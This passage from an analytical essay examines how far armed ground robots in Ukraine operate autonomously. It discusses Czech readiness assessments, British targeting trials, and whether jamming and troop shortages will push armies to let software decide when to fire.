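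There appears to be no verified public case of an armed UGV choosing and attacking a target by itself in war. 24 Kanal (2026) reports that heavy drones set robots down behind Russian lines and that the robots then advance autonomously towards assigned targets, but it offers no evidence. Even if the report is accurate, a robot that drives itself to a bunker chosen by a person and explodes there has not selected its own target. Under the American definitions, it would be a semi-autonomous weapon with autonomous driving.

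Shmyrov's examples include the Khyzhak, an automated turret that uses cameras, microphones and radar to shoot down attack drones. If Ukrainian designers have let software make any firing decisions, they have probably done so here, because the targets are fast and have no one aboard. But a person may still approve each shot, as Shmyrov's Level 4 would require.

Without a verified case, it is reasonable to say that autonomous attack is not normal practice in Ukraine, but not that it has never happened. A video of a machine gun firing looks the same whether an operator or the software triggered it, and a unit that had let the software fire might not disclose it.

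### The Czech assessments and the Kenya trial

Two assessments by Czech military researchers conclude that support is currently a more practical role for UGVs than direct combat. The earlier one, *Current Challenges for Utilization of Combat Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Zahradníček, Hrdinka and Böhm, 2025), reports that armed UGVs can fire from fixed positions and fill gaps between infantry outposts, but aren't ready to lead a fast-moving attack. It states that a person must verify each target because fully automatic identification still isn't good enough. It also reports that unstabilised machine guns used too much ammunition for their effect in field trials.

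Böhm and colleagues came to a similar view in 2026. Their practitioners voted for supply over attack, which fits that view. The paper also rates how ready UGVs are for each role, which adds information beyond the votes.

| Role | Practical readiness | Exposure to combat |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing mines and bombs | High | Medium |
| Guarding a site | Medium to high | Low to medium |
| Carrying supplies | Medium | Medium to high |
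| Evacuating casualties | Medium | High |
| Exploding UGV | Medium | High |
| Direct fire support | Low to medium | High |

An exploding UGV gets the same readiness rating as one that carries supplies or wounded soldiers, although it is built to destroy. Driving to a chosen spot and detonating is fairly simple, whereas fire support requires the vehicle to find targets, aim and avoid friendly troops as the situation changes. The ratings therefore follow the complexity of the task more closely than whether it involves killing, as one would expect from researchers assessing feasibility rather than ethics.

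The two assessments don't independently confirm each other, because Zahradníček and Böhm worked on both. The 2026 paper also started by assuming that UGVs would be most useful for reducing risk to soldiers, and concluded much the same. Ukrainian practice supports the conclusion better, since Ukraine's army uses UGVs mainly for supply and evacuation even though it has strong reasons to try attacking with them. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) likewise predicts that ground robots will matter most in supporting roles for the foreseeable future, partly because soldiers can climb, jump and wade where wheels and tracks can't go.

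Ground robots in supporting roles can still contribute to killing. The UGVs that scouted in the British Army's Kenya exercise, for instance, were linked to ASGARD, the army's AI-enabled command and targeting network. New Atlas reports that in earlier British trials, ground robots cued the HX-2, a drone that can wait in the air before attacking. It doesn't explain who checked the targets.

Scouting for an attack drone would count as reconnaissance in a survey, and most respondents to the Georgia Tech survey accepted reconnaissance even by an autonomous robot. Some of them might have answered differently if they had known the robot would pass its findings to an attack drone. A ministry could keep its UGVs unarmed, stay within what the public says it accepts, and still automate most of the work that leads to a strike.

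### Technology or a judgement about killing

People may keep UGVs to simple tasks because the machines are bad at hard ones or because of a judgement about killing. The limit should loosen as the machines improve only if the first reason explains it. Ukraine's experience supports that explanation for the jobs UGVs do. The 3rd Assault Brigade set up its first dedicated UGV unit around the middle of 2024, and within about two years Ukrainian UGVs had gone from carrying ammunition to holding positions and attacking trenches. This change didn't require overcoming moral objections, since operators still decided when to fire, and few of the Australian cadets, for example, had objected to a robot under full remote control.

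The limit on who decides to fire has held so far, and people give different reasons for it. DroneXL attributes it to "deliberate design, not technical limitation". Amir (2026), in *'Not 300 but almost'*, reports that Ukrainian forces were unwilling to automate target selection. Afghan said ethics and the laws of war were behind many of the limits. But he explained that robots could misidentify a person or attack a civilian, which is an objection to errors rather than to machines killing as such.

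Automatic identification isn't yet reliable enough, so both kinds of objection lead to the same practice, and the war can't show which one explains it. An army would provide a clearer test if it had software that identified fighters better than its tired operators do and still required the operators' approval. Until then, anyone who relies on the present limit as a moral commitment may be relying on a technical problem that engineers are trying to solve.

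The first change will most likely be to allow autonomous fire at drones. Shooting down a drone is simple, fast and usually harmless to people, so concerns about recognition and killing give armies little reason to forbid it. Crewed vehicles are a harder case because hitting one can kill the people inside, although they are easier to recognise than fighters in civilian clothes. If armies start to let software target tanks but still not infantry, that will fit a concern about recognition better than a concern about killing.

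### Whether jamming and shortages force the issue

Some people expect war to make armed ground robots autonomous regardless of what soldiers or voters prefer, but so far only part of what they predict has happened. They plausibly expect that an army short of troops will replace soldiers with robots, that the enemy will jam the robots' links, and that the robots will then have to operate without human control.

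Axe reports that Ukraine lacks tens of thousands of trained infantry and struggles to fill its 150 line brigades. This shortage has clearly pushed Ukraine towards robots, but remote-controlled ones meet much of the need because they take soldiers out of danger. They still need operators, who are also scarce. In *Viktor Pavlov*, an interview with the founder of the 3rd Assault Brigade's UGV school, Pavlov says that soldiers wait eight months for a place at the school.

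Suppose each of October's 1,000 or so daily missions occupied two people for four hours. They would need about 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Software that did all the driving could free most of those people, and more as the fleet grew. But approving a shot takes only seconds or minutes of an operator's day. A shortage of people is therefore a good reason to automate driving and watching, but not the decision to fire.

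Jamming puts more direct pressure on that decision. Böhm and colleagues cite experiments in which jamming completely cut the link between a UGV and its control station. So far Ukrainian units have mostly responded with better links, using satellite internet, fibre-optic cable and small drones that relay the signal. According to 24h's *Ukraine tung 28 robot lao vào phòng tuyến Nga* (2026), an enemy can jam satellite and radio signals, while cables catch on trees and break. Ukraine is therefore trying to fit several control systems to each vehicle.

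If three links each fail 20% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.8% of the time (0.2³). The failures won't be fully independent, since one strong jammer can block both radio and satellite. Adding a cable protects against this without giving the software any new authority. Designers still have to choose whether to lock the gun or let it fire when every link fails.

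Using more machines at once might change this. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, expects dozens or even hundreds of cheap, intelligent drones to attack together from the air, the ground and the sea. If 100 machines each needed one ten-second decision within two minutes, nine people could just manage to approve every shot, provided the requests were spread evenly. Doubling or tripling the number of people to allow for bunching would still cost an army little. Getting live video from 100 machines through heavy jamming would be much harder, and an army that couldn't do it would have to choose between a smaller attack and one in which nobody approves the shots.
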